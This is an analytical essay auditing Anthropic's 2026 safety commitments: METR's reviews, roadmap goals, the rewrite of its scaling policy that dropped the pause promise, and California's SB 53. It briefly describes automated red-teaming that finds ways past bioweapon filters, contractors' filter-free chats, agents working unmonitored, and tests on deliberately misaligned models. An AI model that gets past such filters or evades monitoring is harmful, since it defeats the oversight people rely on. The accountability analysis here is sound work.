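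METR learned far more than it had from the August report, but the public received conclusions it mostly can't check. Those conclusions are still better than an unsupported statement from Anthropic, because METR has its own reputation to protect and no product to sell. It would be more worrying if the hidden evidence pointed clearly one way, but according to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them, so a second group of outside experts might well reach a different conclusion from the same material, and the public can't tell how different it would be.

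The reviews also came late for anyone deciding whether to trust a current model. METR published its misalignment review 67 days after the August report and its review of automated research 83 days after. In the meantime, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's policy calls for it to send a report to outside reviewers at about the same time as its board and ask them to comment publicly within 30 days. Part of the delay may be because METR's more thorough review needed wider access, which Anthropic granted only in October.

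Anthropic was probably not obliged to commission these reviews. Its policy requires a full outside review only when a model has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits so much that outsiders can't assess its conclusions. Anthropic judges that these conditions have not yet both been met. In other cases, it has promised to "work toward" regular outside review.

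Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and its executives, its board or the trust that helps oversee the company can decide that a report counts as heavily redacted. METR's November finding shows that informed outsiders can disagree with Anthropic about how close its models are to such a threshold. This discretion made little practical difference in 2026, because Anthropic invited METR in anyway.

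Other large developers have allowed a shorter review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. xAI did not take part. The pilot covered four weeks, from February 16 to March 16, and METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

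## What happened to Anthropic's dated safety goals?

METR's reviews dealt with the risk from the models Anthropic already has. Anthropic publishes its plans for reducing that risk separately, in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a web page of safety goals with target dates. It set the first goals on February 19, 2026. Most promises in system cards have no deadline, so the roadmap offers a rare chance to see how a company handles a public deadline it set for itself.

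### Goals that Anthropic says don't bind it

Anthropic introduced its roadmap of dated safety goals in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which also dropped the company's implied promise to pause development if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. The goals cover security, safeguards against misuse, model alignment and public policy. Anthropic called them "ambitious, yet achievable" but "not hard commitments", and said it would openly grade its own progress. It also said it would "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious simply because it couldn't achieve them.

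Anthropic published the goals partly to put pressure on itself. Much of the work needs several departments to cooperate and can conflict with commercial priorities, so a public date may prevent delays. The pressure is only reputational. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic says falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company.

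Anthropic's policy blurs the line between goals and commitments. One table lists several of the same goals after the words "We will", as Anthropic's plan for when AI can greatly speed up the work of top research teams. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the policy's commitments weren't really commitments either, and wrote, "We need new words for things." For an audit, even a loosely worded goal counts as a commitment and can have an outcome code, so the auditor doesn't have to settle the distinction.

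### Two security projects and an internal report

Two of the goals were due on April 1. For the first, Anthropic had to choose and start one to three long-range security projects, which it calls "moonshot R&D". Candidates included vetting staff in high-risk jobs and building a miniature research environment under extreme security. On April 2, Anthropic reported that it had begun two, so it **kept** this goal, at most a day late. The goal was easy to meet, since one project would have been enough.

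The other goal concerned customers whose data Anthropic agrees not to retain. These agreements protect confidential information but make misuse harder to detect. Anthropic promised to write an internal report on the problem and, within six weeks of finishing it, either set a new goal or announce that it wouldn't. It finished the report on March 29 and announced on May 5 that it would not set a new goal.

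Anthropic **kept** this goal as its detailed terms defined it. But in the summary above those terms, preserved in its archive of old roadmap text, *Previous goals*, Anthropic said it would "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals" based on the report, and mentioned no alternative. Anthropic explained that it was already doing a major project on data retention for some future models, that other internal processes would keep the work moving, and that it would publish its thinking. It gave no dates for any of this, so the goal led to an undated plan much like those in system cards.

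Anthropic next had to finish the first phase of the miniature research environment by May 15. In this phase, it would list the components needed and do a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it to September 30, saying it wanted to use the resources for broader security improvements that would do more for safety. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

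In October, Anthropic said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the project. It had built prototype environments, measured how much they slowed down work, listed the controls it needed and begun implementing them. But it had prioritised other work over matching physical security.

This goal is best coded as **partly kept**, because the project was supposed to simulate defences against the world's best-resourced attackers, who might well try to get into the building. Anthropic could argue for "kept late", because the first phase required only an inventory and an analysis, and physical controls were part of the description of the whole project.

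The second security project was a prototype of "provable inference", a way to verify that a model's output came from a particular set of weights. A company could use it to detect whether an intruder had secretly altered or replaced its model. Anthropic says it met the September 30 deadline with a prototype that runs on its live systems. It also began signing all the text that passes between models and users inside the company, which exposed one rare and harmless fault.

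Anthropic says it **kept** this goal, and outsiders have slightly more evidence than for the first project because Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* lists a post called "Progress on provable inference for large language models" on its web page. Anthropic now prefers the name "inference verification" because it thinks several methods could give high assurance. The change may be sensible engineering, but the new name would also fit a weaker check than the original goal, which was to sign outputs "reliably, provably".

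### The policy proposals

Anthropic aimed to publish ambitious proposals for managing the AI industry's risks worldwide by July 1. On July 8, it said that its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), dated June, had met this goal.

Anthropic proposes that the largest developers should have to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly engage an independent evaluator. The requirements would apply to companies that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

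The proposals fit the word "globally" in the original goal less well, because Anthropic wrote them mainly for the US federal government and left other countries to adapt them. It also set out a range of options for how a government should block a dangerous model, perhaps the hardest question, instead of choosing one. Still, Anthropic **kept** the goal, which required it to publish proposals, not to persuade anyone to adopt them. Anthropic also wrote in the framework that "self-assessment is not enough" when assessing catastrophic risks, which is a good argument against the way it grades its own roadmap.

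### Red-teaming by machine

The most impressive result concerns the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic pays outsiders to find ways past these filters through a bug bounty. It aimed to develop an internal method by January 1, 2027 that was at least as good at finding them as all these people combined. In February, it was only moderately confident that it would succeed, because this was a research problem.

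Anthropic says it completed the work on October 6, almost three months early. It compared an automated system with bounties it had run between April 20 and September 11. Across 24 combinations of eight forbidden questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

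Anthropic **kept** the goal by its own test, but two differences from the original wording make that verdict less certain. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic reports a comparison only for biological ones. The goal was also to match the participants' collective ability, but the published figures compare the system with the best single submission each time. A system could beat that submission and still miss weaknesses that other participants found. Anthropic judged the system's findings more substantial in aggregate and plans to publish a more detailed post, but has not said when.

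Better methods of attacking the filters also don't help where the filters are off. About 50,000 contractors had chats that bypassed the filters, according to The Next Web, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these contractors. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so nobody was alerted to suspicious conversations. Anthropic could meet its red-teaming goal without discovering this.

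### The goal on Claude's constitution

Claude's constitution is a public document in which Anthropic describes the character and principles it wants its models to have. The goal, due on October 1, was for Anthropic to check more completely and systematically that it trains Claude to follow the constitution. The goal had several parts, and Anthropic's results varied among them.

Anthropic reports that it kept its public constitution up to date and measured how well its models followed it. Readers can confirm from its recent system cards that it also used interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in its alignment assessments.

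Anthropic did less than it intended to challenge its own arguments that its models are safe. One way to challenge them is to deliberately train a misaligned model and see whether the usual tests catch it. In its August risk report, Anthropic used such experiments to argue that severe hidden misalignment was "somewhat unlikely", which is not a strong conclusion. In February, Anthropic had been more confident about this part of the goal than about the interpretability part, which it later completed.

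Anthropic also checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution, then stopped doing so routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A later run on another sample found nothing either. These results are a reasonable but not conclusive case for saving the effort. Anthropic had designed the check to look for problems that Claude could detect, so it could easily miss others. A check for rare failures may also be worth running even if it usually finds nothing.

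On October 19, Anthropic retired the whole goal, saying it wanted to think about which alignment goals are most effective. It kept only a promise to keep the public constitution current. The retired goal was the roadmap's only alignment goal, so the roadmap now has no dated goal for alignment. On October 20, Jurkovic and colleagues published their critical review of Anthropic's evidence on misalignment. The goal should be coded as **partly kept**, with the routine check on training data coded separately as **dropped**.

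Anthropic also loosened its remaining promise, which was originally to update the public constitution within 90 days of relevant internal changes. In July, it "clarified" that the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the new text. If it rewrote the constitution in early January and deployed such a model in early June, the public version would be due in early September instead of early April. The new rule is easier to check when the model is public, since outsiders can see a release but not an internal edit.

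| Original goal | Original date | Result | Outcome code | Who judged the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start one to three long-range security projects | April 1, 2026 | Two under way by April 2 | Kept | Anthropic |
| Write a report on data retention, then set a new goal or decline to | April 1, 2026, for the report | Report finished March 29; new goal declined May 5 | Kept | Anthropic; the report is internal |
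| Finish the first phase of a high-security research environment | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30; little work on physical security | Partly kept | Anthropic |
| Build a prototype of provable inference | September 30, 2026 | Prototype running on live systems | Kept | Anthropic |
| Publish policy proposals | July 1, 2026 | Document dated June; goal declared met July 8 | Kept | Anthropic; readers can judge the document |
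| Make checks against Claude's constitution systematic | October 1, 2026 | Some parts done, one stopped; goal retired October 19 | Partly kept | Anthropic; system cards show some of the work |
| Match bug-bounty participants with internal red-teaming | January 1, 2027 | Completed October 6, 2026 | Kept | Anthropic, using its own comparison |

### The goals still open

A copy of the roadmap from November 24 has no update later than October 19. Anthropic last changed the web page for its wider policy on December 2, where Anthropic still lists version 3.4, in force since July, as the current one. In early December, five goals were open, all **not yet due**:

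- **December 15, 2026:** a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies
- **January 1, 2027:** a system that investigates attacks on or through Anthropic's products with little or no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks on some of them
- **January 1, 2027:** central records of all critical AI development inside the company, which AI would search for security threats and bad behaviour by staff or models
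- **January 15, 2027:** a policy framework on controlling the pace of AI development, or an explanation of why Anthropic decided against publishing one
- **July 1, 2027:** a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements

The January goal on central records may matter most. Anthropic admitted in August that some of its AI agents had worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and it thinks AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. But the goal's title begins with "Moving toward", so almost any progress would meet it. The two policy goals look easier to meet. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation on both subjects. Anthropic has evidently done much of the thinking, though the essay isn't the detailed proposal the company promised on evaluators' funding, access and independence.

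### Follow-through, moving targets or ordinary planning?

By December, six of Anthropic's goals had reached their final deadlines. Anthropic met four of them (67%) and partly met the other two. This count excludes the red-teaming goal, which Anthropic finished before its January deadline. Two other goals with the same deadline are still unfinished, so counting only the early one would inflate the rate to 71% (five of seven).

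Six goals are too few for the completion rate to mean much, and they differed greatly in difficulty. In February, Anthropic was "highly confident" of meeting both April goals, and it met them. It was less sure of the red-teaming and constitution goals, and it finished one early and fell short on the other. Its forecasts were roughly right, which is useful context for its next set. The shortfall is also some evidence that Anthropic didn't choose only goals it was sure to meet.

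A critic could point instead to the delayed security project, the looser rule on updating the constitution and the retired alignment goal. The delay is the easiest of these to defend. Anthropic announced it before the deadline and gave a reason, and in October it was planning to run models in isolated environments, so it hadn't quietly abandoned the project. The new date also fell within the six months Anthropic had originally allowed for answering each project's main questions. But outsiders can't tell whether the broader security programme moved faster in return, because its target date stayed at July 1, 2027.

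The retired alignment goal is harder to defend. Anthropic announced that it was retiring the goal 18 days after the deadline, when it knew it had done less than it planned. It did not replace the goal. It did explain what was missing, whereas a company determined to hide failure would have called the goal complete. Even so, retiring a goal after falling short of it comes close to what Anthropic had said it would strive to avoid.

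The roadmap mostly seems to be a useful record of ordinary research planning. Some projects went faster than expected, some lost resources to other projects, and one check turned out to be less useful than hoped. Alignment is the exception, because Anthropic changed its plan there and has no new goal to measure the change against.

### Does the update log show every change?

Anthropic's log had 12 entries by October 19, covering every change of date or wording found in the archive or in an earlier copy of the roadmap. OpenAI, by contrast, removed a sentence about its API from its deep research card without any visible note in the later text.

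The archive is less complete than the log. In May, Anthropic gave the new deadline for its delayed security project as September 30 in the log but September 15 in the goal itself. In July it changed the goal to September 30 and called the September 15 date a typo, which is plausible because both dates had appeared on the same page. But the archived version of the May goal shows only September 30, so readers need an outside copy to see the goal as it was before the correction.

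In October, Anthropic also added data-centre security and platform security to the list of improvements due in July 2027. The archive has no earlier version of this goal. Anthropic only has to complete a "strong majority" of the list, so adding items could make the target easier or harder to reach, depending on how many there are and how difficult they are. Readers need to know what was on the list before and after the change to tell which.

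Anthropic can also be late in updating the log. Two goals were due on September 30 and October 1, but Anthropic posted no entry until October 19, when it posted five at once. Until then, the log had no explanation for either overdue goal.

### What a public list adds, and what it still hides

OpenAI set no deadline for its study of emotional reliance. For most of its own goals, Anthropic set a deadline and described success in advance, then reported the result in the same place. It also stated how confident it was, so readers could tell which goals it would probably meet and which it might miss. When it changed its mind about a goal, it had to say so in writing.

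Even with the list, the public has to trust Anthropic. As Williams and Freund observe, the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic withholds parts of the roadmap to protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers, but gives the full version to its board, the trust that helps oversee it and all full-time employees. This is a real check, because many people inside the company could notice a false claim of success, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. But the public would still depend on one of them speaking up.

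Anthropic could have outsiders grade its roadmap progress without setting up a new process, because its February risk report included a section on that progress and outside reviewers already read these reports. However, METR's two reviews of the August report covered only misalignment and automated research.

The choice of goals also limits what the results can prove. Anthropic could satisfy the data retention goal by announcing that it would do nothing more, and it can satisfy the January goal on the pace of AI in a similar way. These escape clauses are honest, but they commit Anthropic only to giving an answer. The goals also measure the work done, not how much safer it made anyone. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for the goals, which would at least show how much effort it was making.

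In March 2026, Williams and Freund hoped that other companies would publish roadmaps too. It is unclear whether any has. Since releasing Astra, OpenAI has announced comparable plans, including giving more detail on its monitoring "in the coming months" and rewriting its safety framework, but these plans appear in separate documents, so outsiders have to compile the list.

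## What happens when a company rewrites its promise?

A company that rewrites its safety framework can follow the new text exactly without doing what it originally promised. An auditor who reads only the current version won't notice.

Anthropic's testing schedule is a small example. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months. It later disclosed that it had finished one round three days late. In version 2.0, published in October 2024, it extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one led to rushed, lower-quality tests. The explanation is believable, but a five-month gap would break the first version and comply with the second. An auditor therefore has to list the commitments in each version, look for each one in the next, and give an outcome code to any that have disappeared.

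The most disputed rewrite so far is version 3.0 of the same policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. It introduced the roadmap and the regular risk reports, and it ended Anthropic's promise to stop if it couldn't make its models safe enough.

### What the earlier versions said about pausing

Anthropic built version 1.0, from September 2023, around AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The more dangerous a model's abilities, the higher its level and the stricter the safeguards it needed. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build stronger models advanced faster than its safeguards. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

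Version 1.0 had one narrow exception. Anthropic could imagine loosening the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. In a footnote, it added that dangerous models at other companies would not justify Anthropic's own models being dangerous.

By version 2.2, in May 2025, the exception was much wider. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections, and so posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic lowered them, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund trace the wider exception to version 2.0.

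Version 2.2 kept the main promise. Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards. If Anthropic couldn't meet the ASL-3 standard even with temporary measures, it would replace the model with a weaker one or delete the model's weights, and it would pause the training of comparable models until its security was good enough. The governance section covered procedures and exercises for a pause but no longer mentioned finances.

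Anthropic also loosened some requirements shortly before it would have had to meet them. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it had models at the level below. On May 14, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that few employees were capable of stealing a model and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting around the safeguards. That may well be right, but Anthropic made the change shortly before it activated ASL-3 protections later that month.

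### What changed in version 3.0

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It moved several of its old obligations into the second group.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Outcome code for the old promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pausing | Don't train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Delay a highly capable model if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have stronger protections | Changed |
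| Security against state-backed thieves | Required once AI could dramatically speed up AI development | A recommendation to the whole industry | Dropped |
| A written case that risks from misaligned models are acceptable | Required once a model could do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic | Regular risk reports that describe the risk, whatever its level | Changed |
| ASL-3 protections against weapons misuse | Required for models that could help novices make such weapons | Maintain or improve them, whatever rivals do | Carried over |

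Anthropic also added a requirement that its board and the trust that helps oversee the company both approve the risk report if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous. If a rival adopts a clearly better protection at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

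Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed its starting position. It used to start with strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Now it starts with weaker ones and strengthens them only if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic admits in the policy that it often won't know how well its rivals protect their models. When that evidence is missing, the weaker safeguards now stay in place, whereas the old rule would have kept the strong ones.

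Later versions changed some details again. In version 3.0, the threshold for automated AI research was a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Version 3.4 still requires two years of progress in one, but the baseline is now the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. If that pace is equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale each year, progress would have to reach about 81-fold in a year (9 × 9). Anthropic also added a second test, which its models meet if they can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The new definition is clearer, but the first test may be harder to meet than before. If Anthropic reports that no model has crossed the threshold, an auditor needs to know which definition it used.

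### The case for the rewrite

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave the fullest defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to slow or stop development, perhaps for years, if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky saw no faster way to protect models from state-backed thieves. This created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove the pressure before it led to one.

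This argument is convincing, partly because it is awkward for someone inside the company to admit. The judgements had also become close. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the job of an entry-level researcher, but said that ability was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat any model it couldn't clear as having crossed the threshold, but version 3.0 removed that threshold.

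Crossing this threshold would not have forced a pause, though a critic could say that Anthropic escaped a rule just before it applied. The threshold required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case about misalignment, which it had largely begun to provide in its sabotage reports. The thresholds that could have stopped development were further away, but Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years.

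The weakness in Karnofsky's argument is that it supports two different remedies. The company is under pressure because it both judges whether a model has crossed the threshold and faces the consequences if it has. Anthropic removed the consequences, but it could have let someone else make the judgement. In February, when few suitable organisations existed, Karnofsky considered outside review too experimental to depend on. By October, METR staff had desks at Anthropic, so that objection is weaker now.

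Karnofsky also predicted that it would be easier to be honest in risk reports if bad news didn't trigger a shutdown. Anthropic's August report gave a higher estimate of misalignment risk, which fits the prediction. But Anthropic's models had also become more capable, so the estimate might have gone up under the old policy too.

Anthropic's official reason for the rewrite was that if a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted by Futurism. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company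 could slow down by itself without regulation.

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would provide evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was unclear. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping someone make a biological weapon was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still couldn't show that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected a company that paused in such a "grey zone" to look alarmist and encourage its competitors.

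The danger of falling behind is real, but the escape clause in version 2.2 already covered it. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it could have kept the old promise until it needed the exception. Karnofsky conceded that this would not obviously have been wrong, but he thought that the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's work every day and that a last-minute change would set a worse example. OpenAI's partial halt in its work on Astra suggests that a company can withstand some of the disadvantage of slowing down alone, but that delay lasted weeks, and Karnofsky was worried about delays of years.

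The third argument is that a company should withdraw a promise it won't keep. Karnofsky doesn't believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. Williams and Freund compare three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and then use the escape clause, or drop the promise openly and offer something else. They prefer the third, because the escape clause would tempt Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

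Anthropic had at least one other option, which Williams and Freund suggest elsewhere in the same article. It could have replaced its promise to pause, which it didn't expect to keep, with smaller commitments that it could keep whatever its rivals did, such as requiring its board to approve any model above a certain level of ability.

### The case against it

Withdrawing a promise honestly in 2026 doesn't settle whether people were misled in 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its 2023 response to the British government's proposals, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic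 had abandoned commitments that people had relied on. A promise like this can help a company recruit worried researchers and reassure governments, and the company keeps those benefits after it withdraws the promise.

Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause, but also wrote that Anthropic had "always" warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The old texts support this only from version 2.0 onward. In version 1.0, Anthropic allowed for an emergency involving an actor like a rogue state, and it denied in a footnote that rivals' dangerous models could excuse its own. Anyone who relied on the promise in its first year had good reason to think that competition alone would not end it.

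Critics also fear that other companies will weaken their promises as Anthropic did, but without publishing risk reports. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. Karnofsky answers that the other companies' pause promises had little effect anyway, and that good risk reports from Anthropic would pressure them to publish their own. It is too early to tell whether that will happen. METR's four-week pilot suggests that other large developers will accept some outside review, but it was a single exercise rather than a regular duty to report.

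The most serious objection is that Anthropic replaced a limit with goals and descriptions, which leaves outsiders with less assurance that any level of risk would make it stop. If it had released a model in breach of its own pause rule, that would have been news and might have brought in regulators. Williams and Freund doubt that a risk report would have the same effect, even if Anthropic called the risk unacceptable in the report and released the model anyway. But the reports give outsiders far more information about the risk to examine. METR could dispute Anthropic's reasoning about misalignment because Anthropic had set it out in detail.

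Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it, mainly because of the roadmap and the risk reports. They also note that Anthropic didn't lower any protection already in place. They think the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the new policy and how other companies respond. The removal of the promise to pause worried them less than it worried others, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Their forecast was reasonable, but an audit shouldn't judge a broken promise by whether people expected the company to keep it, because a company that nobody believed could then break its promises with little criticism.

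They also argue that if competition is the real problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds everyone. Anthropic has since done more of this, with its June proposals for federal law and Amodei's November essay on pacing AI development.

### The Summer 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger limits. Some cited conditions that depended on competitors. Reviewers said this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, and the institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change it made in version 3.0.

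For the index, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using public documents and a 35-question survey. They sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score.

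The four companies that had weakened their pledges took the top four places. Anthropic's overall grade was unchanged from the winter edition, and its safety framework earned a B-, the best grade of all nine companies. Companies that weakened their pledges can still rank above the others, because a company that never promised to pause has no pledge to weaken. But these results mean that a company can withdraw a major promise without any visible effect on its grade.

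Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Those views could easily influence the grades, but they matter less for the finding about pause pledges, at least in Anthropic's case, because anyone can read the old and new versions of its pledge. Axios' report on the index includes a reply from only one company, the French developer Mistral, which came last. Mistral objected that the method penalises models that customers can download and adapt with their own safety controls, but it didn't address the pause pledges. The article includes no response from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, though all four had completed the survey.

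According to the index, Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has expressed support for a pause. But each would do so only if several well-resourced companies in different countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify, and none has promised to go first. If every company sets this condition, they can all keep their word without slowing down.

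### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI added a similar condition to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite and in the same revision that dropped persuasion. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promised to do four things first:

- confirm rigorously that the risks have really changed
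- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level

Fortune reported criticism of the clause at the time, including from Max Tegmark, president of the institute that publishes the index.

OpenAI's clause is narrower than the one Anthropic had in version 2.2 because it applies only after a rival has released a dangerous system. Anthropic's clause applied once a rival was about to pass a threshold. An auditor can also check for the promised public acknowledgement.

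The third condition is a weak limit because once one company has released a model that can help people carry out severe cyberattacks, a second such model may add little to the overall risk. OpenAI could then relax its rules and truthfully report that doing so had added almost no risk. If another company followed the same reasoning a month later, it could relax its own rules a little further. The fourth condition slows this process by requiring OpenAI to remain more protective, but OpenAI decides what counts as comparable or more protective.

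OpenAI's promise to meet these conditions is a conditional commitment, coded **not yet due** until OpenAI uses the clause. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, so an auditor should save the 2025 wording now and check whether all four conditions remain in the new version.

### How to tell an honest revision from a retreat

Companies must be able to change their safety policies, because some rules prove unworkable and some risks prove smaller or larger than expected. Karnofsky wants outsiders to judge each change on its merits instead of assuming that any loosening is bad. That is fair, but outsiders need enough time and information to do so. Four criteria would help them, and version 3.0 is a good test of each.

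A company should announce a change before the old rule would have forced it to act. Anthropic did this for the thresholds that could have required a long pause, whereas xAI objected to its own limit on lying only after releasing a model that exceeded it. The public should also see a new policy before it takes effect. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to publish updates "before any changes take effect", but it announced version 3.0 on the day it came into force. In version 3.0, it promises only to publish updates "prior to or on" the date they take effect. Even a month's notice would have let critics raise the problem of version 1.0's footnote while Anthropic could still respond.

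A company that rewrites a promise should give reasons specific enough for outsiders to test, and those reasons should indicate what would make it restore the old rule. Anthropic did this well. It cited the unclear evidence, the political climate and the disadvantage of acting alone, and Karnofsky answered objections at length. If a law bound every developer to strong safeguards, most of the case for dropping the promise to pause would disappear, and Anthropic should be willing to restore it.

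Anthropic keeps every version since 2023 on its website, so anyone can find the footnote in version 1.0. It also published marked-up comparisons for several smaller updates, including versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but its list of versions has none for 3.0, the biggest change. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, so a table showing what happened to each old commitment would be more useful. Anthropic could have made one in a day or two.

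A new commitment carries similar weight to the old one if it would prevent roughly the same things. When Anthropic doubled its testing interval in 2024, it kept the same kind of safeguard and hoped for better tests in return, so the two commitments were at least comparable. Version 3.0 of its policy doesn't meet this standard, because even if a risk report shows that a model is too dangerous, Anthropic doesn't have to hold the model back unless one of the conditions about its rivals applies. In April, Anthropic gave its oversight trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, which makes the reports more trustworthy but doesn't set a limit on risk.

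The last criterion should count most, because a company can easily meet the other three while giving up much of what it promised. By that standard, version 3.0 was a retreat, although Anthropic explained it unusually openly.

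## Can the law hold a company to what it wrote?

Anthropic did not need a regulator's approval to withdraw its promise to pause. But since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and older laws against deceiving customers and investors can also apply to safety statements. How much each law helps depends on which documents it covers, who can enforce it and what they must prove. None of them clearly requires a company to carry out a plan such as "we intend to study this risk".

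### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the risks of using models inside the company. But a developer only has to describe its approach to each subject, so it chooses its own rules.

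A developer that breaks those rules after publishing them can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on the severity. Only California's Attorney General can sue, so customers, rivals and campaign groups can only complain. The current Attorney General, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's AI laws, according to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

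SB 53 also covers part of the system card. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put these summaries in the card. These duties concern work the company has already done, and they don't require it to carry out plans it mentions elsewhere in the card.

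The California Legislature banned developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also banned large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither ban applies to statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith.

A company might write in a system card that it intends to study whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. If it has no such intention, the Attorney General could treat the sentence as false. If it meant to do the study but cancelled it six months later, the sentence was true when written, and the company has broken no rule unless its framework also included the study.

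The subject of the promise matters too, because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The definition covers only single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. A promise to study emotional reliance falls outside this definition, and OpenAI's promise to rethink its persuasion tests most likely does too.

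The law probably covers Anthropic's reports on its roadmap goals. Anthropic says the goals aren't binding, but if it falsely claimed to have built a security prototype, the claim could still be a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

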